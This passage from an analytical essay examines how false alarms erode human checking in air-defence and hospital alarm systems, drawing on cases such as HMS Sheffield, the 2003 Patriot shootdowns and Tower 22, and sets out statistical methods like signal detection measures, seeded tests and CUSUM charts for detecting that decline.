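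The unclassified version of the Navy's investigation, as quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, blamed the captain's leadership and a watch team whose readiness for air attack "had disintegrated". The Navy has blacked out the investigating officer's detailed opinions. A House committee report quoted by Time concluded that no action by the crew would have guaranteed avoiding a hit, but that an earlier radio warning and a turn broadside to the Mirage could have made one less likely.

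The operator said the warning had been silenced because of false alarms. No investigator has shown that silencing it contributed to the deaths. An Exocet switches on its radar only for the last part of its flight, so even a working alarm would probably have given the crew less than a minute's warning. Arming the chaff launchers took about 45 seconds.

### HMS *Sheffield*, 1982

The evidence that false alarms affected the crew's judgement is more direct for the British destroyer HMS *Sheffield*, which was attacked five years earlier in the Falklands War. On May 4, 1982, two Argentine Super Étendard aircraft flew low towards the British fleet, climbed briefly to search with their radar, and fired two Exocet missiles. One hit the *Sheffield*, killing 20 people and injuring 26.

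Another destroyer, HMS *Glasgow*, spotted the aircraft as they climbed. According to the Royal Naval Association's *4 May*, the *Glasgow* both went to action stations and alerted the controllers on the carrier HMS *Invincible*, which coordinated the fleet's air defence. The *Sheffield* could not confirm the warning with its own receivers, because its satellite terminal was transmitting on the frequencies the Argentine radar used.

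STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*, an article on a Turkish defence site, paraphrases a 2006 statement by Nick Batho, the *Sheffield*'s air-warfare officer. In the days before the attack, ships had reported the Super Étendard's radar many times, and each time the signal had come from a friendly Sea Harrier. Batho said this had made everyone more sceptical of such reports. The article calls this alarm fatigue, but the phrase does not seem to be Batho's.

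Batho was away from the operations room when the warning came. On returning, Batho first asked whether any friendly fighters were patrolling in the direction of the signal, and was told there were none. The question was sensible after repeated Sea Harrier contacts, and the answer made a real attack more likely, but asking it took time when the crew had almost none. The student drone pilots in the Illinois experiment also spent longer confirming a failure when they expected false alarms.

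Batho gave more weight to other reasons. Intelligence reports had said that Argentina had not fitted Exocets to its Super Étendards, so Batho expected aircraft with ordinary bombs, whose pilots would have to see the ship, and went to the bridge to check the height of the clouds. The ship also had only 48 chaff rockets, enough for three full patterns, which discouraged firing them on a doubtful report. Batho admitted that leaving the operations room was a serious error of judgement, but said that staying might not have changed the outcome.

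Batho, whom many people blamed for the loss, made this statement 24 years later, so it warrants some caution. However, it does not read like an excuse, because false alarms are a small part of it and he apologises without reservation.

The evidence about the *Invincible* is weaker. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *HMS Sheffield* summarises the memoir of Admiral Sandy Woodward, the task group's commander. According to this summary, there had been several false alarms that day and the controller was reluctant to use up chaff without good reason. Popular accounts such as Hampshire Prints' *Royal Navy* go further and say the *Invincible*'s crew classified the contact as spurious because of the earlier false alarms.

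The official Board of Inquiry concentrated on the *Sheffield* itself. According to the UK Defence Journal, it thought that quick, correct reactions might have foiled the attack. It noted that the captain, a submariner, and the second-in-command, a helicopter pilot, both lacked experience of air defence, and it found two officers negligent. These findings do not establish that false alarms led the *Invincible* to discount a true warning, though that remains plausible and has some support from people who were there.

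False reports may not fully explain the *Sheffield*'s response, because the *Glasgow*'s crew had presumably heard many of the same ones and still went to action stations. One difference is that the *Glasgow*'s crew had detected the aircraft themselves, while the *Sheffield*'s crew received the warning second-hand and could not check it. An operator who receives one cropped image and a score is in a position closer to that of the *Sheffield*'s crew.

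### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

A Patriot battery combines a radar, launchers and software that classifies what the radar tracks. It needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years of work with the Patriot air-defence system as an Army psychologist. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects were expected. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and was much more likely to misclassify one as a threat.

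On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both people aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the crew had about a minute to decide, their training had not focused on identifying false alarms, and the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed.

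Commanders then left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says they apparently wanted a person to check each target before the system fired.

The check failed on April 2, when radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

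The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Hawley doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

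The false missile track and the misclassification of the Tornado are both documented, and they caused harm because crews acted on them. In the terms of the earlier experiments, the crews showed too much compliance. Hawley traces this to the Army's overconfidence in the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army then gave crews less training, staffed them with less experienced soldiers and expected them to trust the system without question.

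The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review in January 2005. It also found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

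Nine of the Patriots' eleven engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles. That positive predictive value would be very good for a hospital alarm, but the other two engagements were against friendly aircraft and killed three people.

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that permission, so Hawley concludes that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came after that. The Army had gone from trusting nearly every track to being unable to act on a real one in time, without a period in between when false alarms wore down its crews.

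The Army general who asked for Hawley's help described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long quiet periods make it hard to stay alert, which could slow an operator's response much as alarm fatigue can. The two problems would need different remedies, though, because suppressing false alarms leaves operators with even fewer alerts during a quiet shift.

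### NORAD's speed filters, 2023

Radar operators can also miss an object because their software removes it from the display. In early February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the United States, General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, admitted that the command had not detected earlier Chinese balloons, which intelligence agencies identified later.

VanHerck later explained that the radars used speed filters, which he called velocity gates. Large radars pick up huge numbers of birds, patches of weather and other slow objects, which would otherwise obscure the aircraft and missiles that operators need to see. The filters hide anything below a set speed, including balloons, which drift with the wind.

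NORAD tracked the balloon that crossed the country in 2023, so the filters do not explain why it got so far. It is also unclear how many of the earlier balloons the filters screened out. There is no evidence that anyone had tightened the filters over the years, so this is an example of a fixed gap in detection rather than threshold drift.

After a fighter shot that balloon down on February 4, NORAD adjusted the filters so that operators saw more slow objects. Fighters then shot down three more objects, one off Alaska on February 10, one over the Yukon on February 11 and one over Lake Huron on February 12. President Biden said on February 16 that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. One may have been a small balloon that an Illinois hobby club had lost track of that weekend. The missiles cost more than $400,000 each, and the first one fired over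 Lake Huron missed.

After NORAD opened the filters, it began to see what it had been missing, but it had no good way to check the new tracks. A fighter pilot flying past a small balloon at several hundred kilometres an hour gets only a brief look at it, and officials were under heavy political pressure not to let another one through. A unit that lowers its threshold after a public failure could likewise face more referrals, with poor means of checking them and strong reasons to treat each one as hostile.

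### Tower 22, 2024

Tower 22 was a small American base with about 350 troops in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. At 5:35 a.m. on January 28, 2024, an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a *Washington Post* account of the Army's investigation.

About 90 minutes before the attack, the base received an intelligence report that local militias had discussed a drone attack online, and its second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant. At 5:31, the radar screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew were using a powerful camera to watch an American drone come in to land. They had four minutes to respond to the unknown object, but nobody assessed it as a threat or ordered people to take cover.

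The crew told investigators that they never saw the attack drone on their screens. They described two objects they had judged to be birds or too far away to worry about. The investigators concluded that the crew had failed to assess the unidentified aircraft.

Alarm fatigue would fit these facts. The radars could not distinguish drones from other objects, so operators had presumably watched many birds cross their screens without consequence. But the published account mentions no history of false alarms, and it omits how many unknown tracks the crew had seen before and how they had handled them. It also omits whether the crew had checked such tracks more carefully at the start of their deployment, as would be expected with alarm fatigue. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, and this evidence may be in the withheld pages.

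The investigation documented several other causes. The night crew worked twelve-hour shifts and suffered from "cumulative exhaustion". An enlisted soldier was in charge at the time of greatest danger, and the crew did not feel they had the authority to make important decisions. They were confused about who was responsible for what, and the base's training and drills were inadequate.

Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot down drones. It also refused a request for a better drone-detection radar. In an article reposted by iSideWith, an airman who had served at Tower 22 the year before said one of its radars was "broken 80 percent of the time". A soldier told The Intercept (2024) that small outposts in the region relied on warnings sent from elsewhere by secure telephone, and that soldiers sometimes passed them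 on by knocking on doors.

These problems could explain the failure even if there had been no earlier false alarms. Ordinary fatigue from too little sleep also makes checking slow and careless. The Army responded by cutting the night shift to eight hours, sending more leaders and increasing training. None of those changes would have reduced the number of birds on the radar, if the birds were part of the problem.

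### False alarms supplied by an enemy

The militants who attacked Tower 22 may have timed their drone to arrive while the base's own drone was landing. An opponent who can watch a defender's routine can also influence it by setting off warnings without attacking.

The best-known example comes from the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Egypt's army repeatedly held exercises beside the Suez Canal, which separated it from Israeli forces. According to its chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, it also called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times that year. In the spring, reports of an imminent attack led Israel to mobilise some of its forces and prepare for war, at a cost usually put in the tens of millions of dollars. No attack came, which seemed to confirm the judgement of Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, that war was unlikely.

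In early October, Egypt again moved large forces up to the canal and called it an exercise. Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Israel did not order a general mobilisation until the morning of October 6, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

The Israeli commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat put most of the blame on a mistaken belief among intelligence officers, rather than on the false alarm in the spring. The officers believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and they interpreted contrary evidence to fit that belief. The spring alarm made the belief harder to challenge, since the people who had taken the threat seriously had apparently wasted a great deal of money. Historians disagree about whether Egypt meant the spring alarm as a deception or had really considered attacking then, but the effect on Israel would have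 been much the same.

An opponent can deliberately trigger false alarms in a sensor, as well as in an intelligence service, by repeating the visible part of an attack without attacking or by showing the defender many harmless objects that resemble real threats. Every check uses the defender's resources, and the defender may eventually stop checking or change the settings. The opponent benefits either way, and can learn which kinds of approach no longer bring a response.

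Deliberate false alarms are harder to filter out than accidental ones. Suppose an enemy places an extra 100 harmless decoys an hour in view of the 40 platforms in the earlier example, and the decoys' scores follow the same distribution as those of real threats.

| Threshold | Ordinary false referrals an hour | Imitations referred an hour | Share of referrals that are real, without imitations | Share that are real, with imitations |
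|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 200 | 75 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 3.09 | 20 | 46 | 8.5% | 2.7% |

The imitations make little difference at the lower threshold, where the operator is already overloaded. At the higher threshold, they more than triple the number of false referrals and remove most of the improvement in predictive value. Raising the threshold further would remove the same proportion of imitations and threats, so telling them apart would require better information.

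These tactics also have drawbacks for the opponent. Exercises use fuel and reveal how an army would attack, and good imitations take effort to build and place. An alert defender can learn from both. The method works best when the exercise or imitation is cheap and the defender's response is expensive, as Israel's mobilisation was.

### How air defence differs from a hospital

Nurses see real emergencies much more often than most air-defence crews do. Nurses in the larger Philadelphia study had an alarm that needed action roughly once per long shift. The crews of the *Stark* and Tower 22 could serve a whole deployment without a real attack, so nearly everything they learned from experience suggested that warnings were harmless. If alarm fatigue depends on the share of alarms that prove real, it should be worse in air defence than on a ward. Stricter discipline and the fear of being killed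 might partly offset this, but Ukrainians' declining response to air-raid alerts suggests that fear alone is not enough.

Air-defence crews also have less time. Nurses in the same study typically took around ten minutes to respond. The people at Tower 22 had four minutes between the first radar track and the explosion, the *Stark*'s crew had about two minutes between the first launch and impact, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one. A delay that no hospital researcher would consider dangerous could use up all of that time.

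A radar operator who dismisses a track as a bird may never learn whether that was right, because the track can leave the screen without anyone confirming what it was. Nurses usually do find out, because they can check the patient and the next set of readings, and a colleague will hear if the patient gets worse. The unequal feedback that pushes thresholds upward is therefore likely to be stronger in air defence, and operators get little practice in telling harmless tracks from dangerous ones.

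If one type of heart-rate alarm has never mattered in ten thousand cases, a hospital can change the limit with some confidence that next year's patients will be similar. For an air-defence unit at war, a long record of harmless tracks is weaker evidence, because the enemy can study how the unit responds and adapt. The enemy may also have deliberately produced some of those tracks.

The largest difference between hospitals and air-defence units is the harm that can follow when someone believes a false alarm. A nurse who answers one loses a few minutes and rarely harms the patient, but an air-defence crew that acts on one can kill people. In July 1988, fourteen months after the attack on the *Stark*, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the same waters, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending to attack, although the ship's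 own systems recorded that it was climbing. After the *Stark* attack, the Navy had changed its rules of engagement and removed three of that ship's officers from their posts. That attack does not fully explain the *Vincennes* shootdown, but every captain in the Gulf knew what could happen if he waited too long to fire.

Military units therefore have a reason, which hospitals mostly lack, to limit referrals. In the 40-platform example, suppose that confirming a referral leads directly to an attack, and that operators wrongly confirm one false referral in 10,000. With 200 false referrals an hour, the unit would attack something harmless about every 50 hours. With 20 an hour, it would do so about every 500 hours, but the system would refer far fewer threats. A unit could reduce the danger without missing those threats by requiring another check between confirmation and firing. The Patriot commanders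 tried to separate those two steps by putting their launchers on standby, but an order that the tactical director meant as preparation still released the missile.

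## How to tell that the check is eroding

The figures a unit is most likely to have on its referral system are the number of referrals and the share that operators dismiss. Neither measures whether operators still recognise threats.

A high dismissal rate is normal when threats are rare. In the 40-platform example, an operator who judges every case correctly dismisses 98.5% of referrals, while one who dismisses everything without looking dismisses 100%.

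A falling referral count is just as ambiguous. If it drops from 203 an hour to 100, engineers may have improved the model, or there may be fewer vehicles on the roads. Someone may also have raised the threshold, or a sensor may have failed.

### What the routine logs can show

Most systems could record more useful things than these totals, though each has its own weaknesses.

| Measure | What a change may reveal | How it can mislead |
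|---|---|---|
| Response time | Operators are putting off referrals | It also rises when other work is urgent |
| Time spent per case | Operators are hurrying | It falls as people gain experience, and an image left open during a conversation counts as checking |
| Share never opened | Operators are overloaded or have given up | Someone can open every case and dismiss it at once |
| Dismissals without consulting another sensor | Operators are making less effort to confirm | Some cases are obvious, and sometimes no other sensor has a view |
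| Agreement between operators | Operators differ in skill or standards | Two people who dismiss everything agree perfectly |
| Changes to settings | The system is referring a narrower range of inputs | One broad exclusion can matter more than twenty small edits |

The slowest and fastest cases are worth tracking as well as the average, both for response time and for time per case. On the Philadelphia ward, for example, the median response time alone would not have shown that nurses left some alarms unanswered for almost an hour.

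Agreement is especially hard to interpret when threats are rare. Two operators who each dismiss a random 99% of cases will agree on about 98% of them by chance. Statistics that correct for this become unstable when nearly every answer is the same. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), airport staff rated images for several kinds of flaw. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.85 for objects in impossible positions but only 0.04 for distortion, which hardly anyone reported seeing.

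A unit can measure the combined effect of changes to its alert settings by running a fixed set of recorded threats through the current settings every week. It can then compare the share referred for human review with the share referred under the settings that commanders originally approved. This is more informative than counting the changes because it would show the total loss even if each change had removed only a few threats. It would also expose exclusions, which tend to stay in place for years. It would not reveal a new kind of decoy that is missing from the recorded set.

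### Separating skill from willingness

An operator who starts missing threats may have become worse at recognising them, or may now want more evidence before raising an alarm. Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations, but only if the unit knows both how many threats the operator catches and how many harmless referrals they confirm as threats.

Let H be the share of known threats that the operator confirms, and F the share of harmless referrals that the operator confirms. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. Then:

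d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the operator is to raise an alarm. It is zero when the operator misses threats at the same rate as they wrongly confirm harmless referrals, and it rises as reluctance grows.

Suppose in January a unit slips 100 known threats into the queue and also checks the operators' decisions on 1,000 harmless referrals. Operators A and B each confirm 90% of the threats and 5% of the harmless referrals. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, each has a d′ of about 2.93 and a criterion of 0.18. By June, each confirms only 75% of the threats.

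| Operator and month | Threats confirmed | Harmless referrals confirmed | d′ | Criterion | d_a (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, January | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 | 2.66 |
| A, June | 75% | 1.2% | 2.93 | 0.79 | 2.28 |
| B, June | 75% | 15% | 1.71 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

By these figures, A still separates threats from harmless objects as well as before but is now much more reluctant to raise an alarm. B is as willing to raise one as before but confuses threats with harmless objects more often. Reminding A of the consequences of a miss might help, whereas B may need rest, training or clearer images. With this many cases, each d′ is uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so the drop in B's d′ is far too large to be chance.

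The calculation fails if an operator catches every threat, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number confirmed and one case to the total, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31.

More seriously, d′ can change when only willingness has changed. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional airport screeners to inspect some bags as they would at work, and to clear others only if they recognised every object as harmless. The analysis excluded ten screeners because they barely changed their behaviour.

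The other 21 found more of the threats they knew from training (90% instead of 79%), but also rejected more harmless bags (25% instead of 9%). Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although eye tracking showed they looked at the threats just as often. They typically took 9.5 seconds to correctly clear a harmless bag, up from 5.9, so a change in time per case may also reflect willingness to reject a bag instead of skill.

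The likely reason for the fall in d′ is that threats vary in difficulty. The evidence for threats is then more widely spread than the evidence for harmless objects, which breaks the assumption of equal width behind d′. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating an alternative, d_a, which allows for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence for harmless objects divided by the spread for threats. In a second experiment, where screeners rated their confidence in each decision, s averaged about 0.54. The researchers suggest using 0.5.

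On this measure, A has lost some skill after all. If A's d_a had stayed at 2.66 while A's hit rate fell to 75%, A would have confirmed only about 0.2% of the harmless referrals, and d′ would have risen to about 3.5. A unit that relied on d′ alone could therefore conclude that an operator was improving when the operator was dismissing more threats. The value of 0.5 comes from baggage images, so a unit would have to estimate its own.

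### Finding misses that nobody has reported

Operators' logs are not enough to calculate the hit rate (H), because a threat that an operator wrongly dismissed looks the same in the logs as a harmless object that the operator correctly dismissed. There are three ways to find such misses.

A seeded test places an artificial threat in the operator's normal stream of work and records whether the operator catches it. If the software adds the threat to the queue, the test covers only the operator. If it adds the threat to the sensor data, the test also covers the detector, the threshold and any filters, so it can reveal threshold drift. Either way, the system must reliably withdraw the threat before anyone can fire on it, since a Patriot battery has already launched at a missile that did not exist.

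In a blind re-review, a second person examines a random sample of dismissed referrals without knowing the first operator's decision. If operators in the example recognise only half of the threats they receive, they wrongly dismiss about 1.5 an hour, and a sample of 400 dismissals would contain about three threats. If they recognise 90%, the sample would contain 0.6 on average. Reviewing 400 cases at 30 seconds each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Because the review uses real threats, nobody has to build realistic imitations.

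The reviewer may make the same mistakes as the operator, though, especially because threats are so rare in the sample. Mixing in some confirmed threats helps, as does giving the reviewer more time or later images of the same place.

Neither re-review nor a test inserted in the queue covers threats that the system never referred. Finding those means examining inputs below the threshold, which takes far more work. At the 2.33 threshold, only about one unreferred input in 19,700 is a threat. To have a 95% chance of including even one, reviewers would have to check a random sample of about 59,000 inputs, which would take some 490 hours.

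Sampling mostly from scores just below the threshold takes much less time. In the example, inputs that score between 1.5 and 2.33 make up about 6% of those not referred but contain 73% of the missed threats. Reviewing about 4,600 of them would take 39 hours and give the same 95% chance of including a missed threat. But the detector may give a good decoy a very low score, so a unit still needs a small random sample from the whole range, along with samples of whatever each exclusion has removed.

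### Artificial threats at airports

Airports have used seeded tests for decades. In threat image projection (TIP), software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without the artificial threat.

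*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether the scores are meaningful. It covers 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

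Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on TIP had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item in the covert tests. But screeners overall caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the artificial ones. TIP scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many real threats get through.

The average TIP score also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. If a military unit reused the same few decoy images, its reviewers could learn to recognise them within weeks, and their scores might hold steady while they got worse at detecting real threats.

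Artificial threats can also look fake. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their own airport and judged 34% of them unrealistic. For example, a projected bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie in plain view on top of a purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

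These flaws seem to make little difference to the scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave the same images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. Threats that were poorly aligned with the objects around them were easier to find, but threats in impossible positions were not. The researchers estimated that without the poor alignment, the airport's TIP miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. However, they could study only flaws that screeners had consciously noticed, and an operator might learn to spot a pasted-in vehicle without being able to explain how.

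It is harder to show that artificial threats improve the detection of real ones, because none of these airport studies compared that detection with and without TIP. Artificial threats should help in theory, because people find targets more easily when targets are less rare. Adding four seeded threats an hour to the queue in the example would raise the share of threats from 1.5% to 3.4%.

The best evidence that such tests help comes from sonar. Mackie, Dennis Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, inserted artificial signals into sonar displays and told people how well they were doing. In four experiments, people detected targets much faster with the added signals and feedback, and the benefit generally grew during the watch. They also spent more time looking at the display, separated targets from noise better and became more willing to report a target,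 though false alarms rose modestly. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators, confirmed the benefits. These were experiments rather than real patrols, but watching a sonar display for rare, faint signals is much closer to military referral than searching luggage is.

Seeded tests could also lead screeners to dismiss real threats. If every threat they ever see is a test, they may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system reveals that it was not a test. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests with real objects partly for this reason.

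A testing programme can itself decay. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that the US Transportation Security Administration had switched off Threat Image Projection (TIP) on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because of software problems. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results, and the agency had no process for checking which airports had. GAO (2016) recommended that the agency ensure complete reporting, and later recorded that the agency had done so.

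The agency's covert tests had a different weakness. When a contractor repeated them at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

### Live exercises

The military equivalent of a covert test is an exercise with real aircraft, vehicles or decoys. It tests the whole chain, from the sensor to a tired night crew, but costs far more than inserting an image.

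Lacdan (2025), in *Army contributes to DOW-wide augmentation of counter UAS capabilities*, describes a simulated drone attack on military sites in Washington in November 2025. Pilots flew drones from several places around Fort McNair by day and again between 2 and 5 a.m., to see whether three installations could detect and stop them. Two officers spent nearly 60 days planning the exercise and needed permission from several government agencies. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Reynolds, said forces usually test counter-drone systems in deserts or other remote areas, rarely where they will use them.

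The Army's account gives no detection results. Even if it did, a few flights would reveal little about how often a crew misses a threat. A crew that detects eight out of ten drones could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. Exercises are more useful for checking the cheaper tests that use seeded drones. If crews catch 95% of seeded drones but only half of the live ones, the seeded drones are too easy to detect.

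### How many tests are enough

Suppose a unit gives a team 30 seeded cases and raises an alert if the team misses five or more. If the team's true miss rate is m, the chance of an alert is:

1 − Σ C(30, k) × m^k × (1 − m)^(30 − k), summed over k = 0 to 4

C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 30 cases the team misses. A team that catches 95% of threats has about a 2% chance of triggering the alert by bad luck, while a team that has fallen to 80% has about a 75% chance.

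| Team's true catch rate | Approximate chance of an alert: 30 cases, 5 or more misses | 30 cases, 4 or more misses | 100 cases, 10 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 90% | 18% | 35% | 55% |
| 85% | 48% | 68% | 94% |
| 80% | 75% | 88% | Over 99% |

A batch of thirty cases can reveal a collapse in the catch rate but will usually miss a decline from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of threats that get through. If a unit runs a batch every week, it also has a better than even chance of at least one false alert in a year, even if its team still catches 95%. It would therefore make sense to run a second batch after a first alert before blaming anyone, because a team that still catches 95% would fail two in a row only about once in 4,000 tries.

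The formula assumes that the cases are independent and equally difficult, so 30 pictures of the same decoy amount to far fewer than 30 tests. Judging individual operators also takes more cases than judging a team. At the European airport, it took about 100 artificial threats per screener to separate stronger screeners from weaker ones reasonably well, and more than 350 to reach the reliability that experts prefer when a poor score affects someone's job.

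Real threats cannot replace the seeded ones, because the unit doesn't know how many it has missed. In the example, operators whose recognition has fallen to 80% wrongly dismiss about 0.6 threats an hour, or about 100 in a week of continuous operation. If the unit later discovers one in 20 of those, it will learn of about five. An air-defence crew that faces one real attack a year would need 30 years to collect 30 real cases, whereas 30 seeded cases take about 15 minutes of operators' time.

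### Tracking gradual change

A control chart plots each batch's result against limits based on normal performance. A team that catches 95% of cases misses an average of 1.5 in 30, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The conventional upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about five misses, which is close to the alert level given earlier.

Because this chart judges each batch separately, a team that missed four cases in every batch would never trigger an alert, even though it was catching only 87% of the threats.

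A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines evidence from successive tests. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 80%, the unit can keep a running score that starts at zero, rises by 8 for every miss and falls by 1 for every catch, but never drops below zero. The weights are 8 and 1 because a miss is about 8 times as strong as evidence for the 80% rate as a catch is for the 95% rate (ln(0.20/0.05) ÷ ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 8).

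With an alert at 28 points, a team that still catches 95% would trigger a false alert about once in 2,200 tests on average. A team that has fallen to 80% would trigger an alert after about 32 tests. The batch rule has slightly more false alerts, about one in 1,900 tests, and takes about 40 tests to detect the same fall. The score's larger advantage is in detecting small, persistent losses. The team that misses four in every 30 gains 32 points and loses 26 in each batch, so its score reaches 28 by the fifth batch at the latest. A score meant specifically to detect a fall to 90% should count a miss as about 13 points and use a higher alert level.

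The same charts can track the weekly replay of recorded threats, the share of referrals never opened, or the time spent per case. Each chart's normal level should come from a period when the unit had good evidence that its checks were working. If the unit recalculates that level every month from recent results, the limits will shift with the decline.

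## Cutting false alarms without missing more threats

Raising the threshold sends operators fewer false referrals, but also fewer real threats. Better information, such as a second sensor or a few more seconds of video, can improve the ROC curve, so the system can make fewer false referrals without missing more threats.

A randomised hospital trial measured what a looser threshold can cost. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, studied patients recovering from surgery. Each wore a pulse oximeter, a sensor that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The alarm limit was 90% for 320 patients and 85% for another 327. (A lower oxygen limit is looser, like a higher threshold in a referral system.)

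The looser limit cut the number of alarms from 1,007 to 395. But 20% of patients monitored with it had oxygen levels of 90% or less for over a minute, compared with 11% under the tighter limit. Levels of 85% or less were also more common, at 6% compared with 2%. Presumably staff using the tighter limit prevented some of these episodes by responding to earlier alarms. The share of alarms that were false fell only from 33% to 28%, so the looser limit removed almost as large a proportion of true alarms as of false ones.

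### Short delays

A delay adds information about how long the abnormal reading lasts. If a patient moves a hand and disturbs the sensor for five seconds, a monitor with a ten-second delay stays silent.

Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1998), in *Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms*, compared alarm delays with lower limits on the same recordings from 200 patients. A 90% limit produced 830 true alarms and 705 false ones. Lowering the limit to 85% removed 82% of all alarms, and an 18-second delay removed about as many, but the lower limit removed fewer false alarms than the delay did. Only 73 episodes reached 85%, so if those were the only true alarms left, about 200 of the 276 alarms remaining at that limit would have been false.

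*Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) describes 200 hours of observation in an intensive care unit, during which 1,214 alarms sounded. Staff took a relevant action within five minutes for only 23% of them. Half of the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less. A 19-second delay would have removed 67% of the alarms that staff ignored or did not answer. Adding software that recognised when staff were washing or repositioning a patient, or clearing an airway, would have reduced those alarms from 934 to 274.

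These figures were calculated from the log, not measured in patients whose alarms were delayed. As in the video studies of nurses, a brief but real problem could also be mistaken for noise. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, asked whether such a delay would be safe and suggested that alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing should still sound at once.

Averaging the signal over a longer period works in much the same way and has the same weakness. Longer averaging may hide real changes in a newborn's oxygen level, according to *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* (2016).

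A delay can cause a military system to miss threats that are visible only briefly, and it uses up warning time. A 19-second delay would have used almost a third of the minute the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado. A unit could limit these problems by saving brief sightings and referring them if the object reappears, and by exempting the fastest kinds of attack from the delay.

### Limits for one patient or place

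A single alarm limit suits some patients badly. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, simulated alarms on the records of 962 patients. With a limit of 90% oxygen saturation and a 15-second delay, 10% of the patients accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate. Few patients had high alarm rates throughout their stay, so staff would have to keep readjusting any limit set for an individual patient.

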